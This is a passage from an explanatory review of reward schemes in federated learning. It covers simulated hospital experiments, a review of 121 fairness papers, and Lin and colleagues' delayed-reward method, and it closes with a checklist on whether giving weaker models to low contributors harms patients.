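The group should also repeat the scoring to see whether the ranks stay the same. Geimer and colleagues warn that unstable scores may put organisations off taking part. In *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2022) simulated six hospitals and repeated the experiment 40 times. Two of the hospitals had scans from the same source in the same proportions, and their average scores were 3.9 and 4.4. The margins of error imply that scores from single runs typically differed from these averages by about 1.4 and 0.8, so one run could easily have put either hospital well ahead. It would be useful to report the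 share of repeat runs in which each pair of participants swaps places, and the share in which anyone moves to a different reward level.

A reward scheme takes computing and staff time, and may make the best model less accurate. Pandl and colleagues' scoring method tested all 63 coalitions of six hospitals in 4.6 seconds. They estimate that 20 hospitals would take 21 hours, which a group could accept if it calculates scores only once. They also mention that 30 participants might be feasible, but scoring them at the same speed would take almost two and a half years.

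### A review of 121 papers

In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) examined how researchers test such schemes. They searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers on fairness or bias in federated learning up to December 2024, and kept 121. They recorded each paper's motivation, definition of fairness, proposed method and test data.

Of the 121 papers, 26 concerned collaborative fairness. Five of those addressed a real use case and three more gave a motivating example. Only one, on detecting attacks on smart electricity grids, ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. Fewer than 10% of all the papers tested their methods on data from the field they were written for. Most researchers divided a standard dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-10 among simulated participants, and represented a disadvantaged hospital as a participant with too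 few examples of some class. These simulations left out the budgets, lawyers and patients that a real hospital has.

The counts are approximate. Taik and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the papers took judgement. Elsewhere they describe collaborative fairness as almost a third of the total, although 26 of 121 is 21%. DBLP indexes titles rather than full texts, so the search probably missed work on rewards whose titles mention neither fairness nor bias, such as Pandl and colleagues' study. Test data has improved a little since 2024. Yu and colleagues used patient records from different US states, and other researchers have used medical images that already belonged to six separate sources and circuit-board photographs from five factory sites. However, no organisation in these experiments decided whether to take part.

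Taik and colleagues find other weaknesses. Many papers describe a network as a server and its clients, and leave out the doctors, patients and regulators whom the model affects. Most change one stage of training, such as how the server combines updates, without examining whether earlier choices caused the problem. Few consider more than one kind of fairness at a time. For example, banks that train a fraud detector together may want it to work equally well at every bank and for every group of customers. Rewards for contribution could work against both aims by penalising a bank that serves a minority population.

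### Who pays for a weaker model

Their main objection to collaborative fairness is that it penalizes patients, who get wrong diagnoses because their hospital received a weaker model. In the three-hospital example, at *ρ* = 0.7, hospital C gets a model with a gain of 16.3 points when it could have had 33, which means about 167 extra mistakes in every 1,000 scans. C's patients are still better off than if their hospital had stayed out, since its standalone gain is only 6 points. But the scheme withholds the better model by design, even though the server could provide it with almost no extra effort.

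The penalty may also fall on hospitals that did nothing wrong. A low score can come from old scanners, too few staff to label images, or patients who differ from the majority. Such a hospital cannot contribute more in response to the incentive, and receiving a weaker model leaves it further behind. Taik and colleagues add that defences against attackers usually allow for false alarms and include ways to correct them, while people who propose collaborative fairness schemes tend to present the penalty as deserved.

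They also question whether extra incentives are needed. Participants already accept the burden of taking part in return for a better model. If that is enough to make them join and contribute, weakening anyone's model achieves nothing.

Defenders of unequal rewards can reply that free-riding also harms patients. Xu and Lyu argue that clinical-trial data is slow and expensive to collect, and that equal rewards are unfair to whoever spent the most on it. If equal sharing drove hospital A away, B and C could train a model with a gain of only 24 points, down from the 33 that C's patients had before.

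This reply supports only mild penalties. If A left and C shared equally with B, C would get 24 points, which is more than the 16.3 it gets at *ρ* = 0.7 with A still there. Keeping A therefore benefits C's patients only if C's reward is above 24, which requires a *ρ* below about 0.31. The reply also assumes that A would leave under equal sharing. A gets 33 points under equal sharing and 24 alone, so it would leave only if its costs, or the harm from helping a competitor, outweighed the 9 points it would lose.

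A group can also relax fairness by choosing a lower *ρ*. Sim and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit by dividing each participant's relaxed reward by its proportional reward. At *ρ* = 0.5, this ratio is 1.25 for B and 1.66 for C, while A keeps the best model. For medical uses, a minimum accuracy for everyone would be safer than relying on *ρ* alone. If that minimum is close to the best model's accuracy, the group could reward large contributors in another way, such as by giving them more say in what the network does next.

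### Unequal at first, equal in the end

Another response is to make low contributors wait for the best model instead of denying it to them. The 2023 method by Lin and colleagues does this for groups that collect data continuously, such as hospitals that gather scans over months:

1. Everyone trains together and receives the latest model. In each round, the server estimates every participant's Shapley value from how well updates agree with the group's, and it keeps a running average.
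2. A statistical test compares the current averages with those from several rounds earlier. When it finds no clear change, the server stops scoring and fixes the scores.
3. In every later round, the server makes *k* random draws to choose who receives the latest model. Those participants train it on their new data and send back updates. Participant *i*'s chance in each draw is

*p_i* = exp(*ψ_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*ψ_j* / *T*)

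where *ψ_i* is its score. A low *T* strongly favours high scorers, and a very high one gives everybody the same chance.

Suppose the server makes four draws per round. A participant with a 20% chance in each draw receives the latest model in 59% of rounds, so its copy is on average 0.7 rounds out of date. A participant with a 2% chance receives it in 8% of rounds, so its copy is on average about 12 rounds out of date. This delay matters while the model is improving quickly, but once the model has almost stopped improving, a copy from 12 rounds ago is nearly as good as the latest one.

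Lin and colleagues prove that a higher score brings a shorter expected wait for a fully trained model. They also prove that the wait for the participant who contributes least is of the same order as everyone else's, provided that participant's delays are no longer than the time the shared model takes to train. The proofs assume that the distribution of each participant's data does not change over time.

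Scoring first is meant to avoid basing rewards on early, unreliable estimates. In a trial with 30 participants, nine of whom had wrong labels on a fifth of their digits, scoring stopped after 55 rounds. By then every score was within about 0.004 of its final value. Across the experiments, scoring generally took about a fifth as long as the reward stage.

The main tests also used 30 participants. The researchers added random noise to between 0% and 90% of each participant's examples. They measured fairness as the correlation between the amount of noise and the participant's loss, so a higher figure means that worse data led to a worse model. The accuracies in the table are low because they are averages over all of training, including the early rounds.

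| Dataset | Fairness: federated averaging | Fairness: CGSV | Fairness: Lin and colleagues | Worst participant: standalone | Worst participant: federated averaging | Worst participant: Lin and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 27.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 13.1% | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Tissue slides | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 13.1% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
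| Share prices | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 51.5% | 49.7% | 58.1% |

The method did best on both measures, and the worst-off participant gained the most from it. When participants learned to play three Atari games with two kinds of noise, it was the fairest method in five of the six combinations of game and noise. In the sixth, participants with more noise tended to score higher in the game.

However, the correlation does not show how small the rewards were. The standard deviation of participants' accuracies was 0.22 percentage points on the digits and 0.006 on the share prices. An organisation seems unlikely to spend money on better data for so small a difference. Lowering *T* widened the spread on the digits to 0.95 points but did not increase the correlation. Lin and colleagues recommend values of *T* from 1/150 to 1, but raising it to just 1/10 reduced the correlation on the digits to 0.12.

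The method partly answers the harm objection, because a poor hospital's patients eventually get the good model. But the incentive is weak for anyone who can wait, so the method suits tasks such as trading, where having the latest model is worth money. A participant could also work hard while the server is scoring and do little once the scores are fixed, but Lin and colleagues assume that nobody does this. Because the scores depend on agreement with the group, a clinic with rare cases might wait the longest. This problem would not show up in the main tests, where examples were assigned to participants at random and everyone therefore had a similar mix of cases.

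### What working networks do

Pandl and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most federated systems gave every participant the model, regardless of how much each had contributed. Kuo and colleagues found the same practice in interviews published in 2025. Neither study describes a network in health, drug discovery or finance that gives better models to larger contributors.

None of the researchers cited so far reports a field test of participation either. In such a test, real organisations would decide whether to join, how much data to supply and when to leave, some under model rewards and others under equal sharing. The claim that model rewards bring in more data or more participants therefore rests on theory and on simulations in which researchers specify how participants respond.

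Pandl and colleagues' study comes closer to a real medical setting than most. They used three large public collections of chest X-rays and made two simulated hospitals from each, with 28,000 training scans per hospital in the main tests. All six hospitals received the same model, and each received a share of a pool of money in proportion to its Shapley value. They calculated this value from a standard measure of how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

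To test whether the rewards encouraged careful labelling, the researchers reversed up to 7.5% of the labels at three of the hospitals. In the example they give, those hospitals' rewards fell by 12%, 42% and 17%, while the other hospitals' rewards rose. A hospital could compare such a loss with the cost of having doctors recheck its labels. The experiment measures the size of the incentive but not how hospitals would respond to it, because the researchers introduced the errors.

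They also scored hospitals on how much they contributed to bias, meaning the gap in performance between men and women or between young and old patients. The shared model worked better for young patients. When each hospital had only young or only old patients, a separate pool for reducing this gap paid the hospital with old patients more than twice as much as the one with young patients in all three pairs. This partly answers Taik and colleagues by showing that a scheme can credit hospitals for treating the patients whom the model serves worst. A group could use the same scores to set model rewards, but its members would have to agree on how much bias matters compared with overall performance.

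### A checklist

Before training:

1. Would participants join and contribute enough if everyone received the same model? If so, leave the models alone.
2. Who will use the models or be subject to their decisions, and what is the lowest accuracy that is safe for them? No reward should fall below it.
3. Why might a participant score low? The rules should treat a lack of money or staff, a legal duty to add noise and unusual patients differently from a refusal to contribute.
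4. Does the test data cover every participant's patients, including those with rare conditions?

In a trial run:

5. Does every participant do better than its standalone model on its own cases, after equal amounts of local training?
6. Who gains least, and how much more would that participant gain under equal sharing?
7. How many percentage points separate the rewards? A correlation without the accuracies behind it is not an answer.
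8. Do ranks and reward levels stay the same across repeated runs and different ways of combining updates?
9. Is the best reward model about as accurate as ordinary federated averaging on the same data?
10. Do any of the models work worse for patients of a particular age, sex or ethnic group?
11. How much do scoring and delivery add to the cost of training?
12. How can a participant challenge its score or an accusation of cheating, and who decides?

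After launch:

13. Who joined, who declined, who left, and how much new data did each participant supply? The group should record this from the first day and compare it with a period or a similar network that has equal rewards. If the unequal rewards make no difference, it should send everyone the best model.
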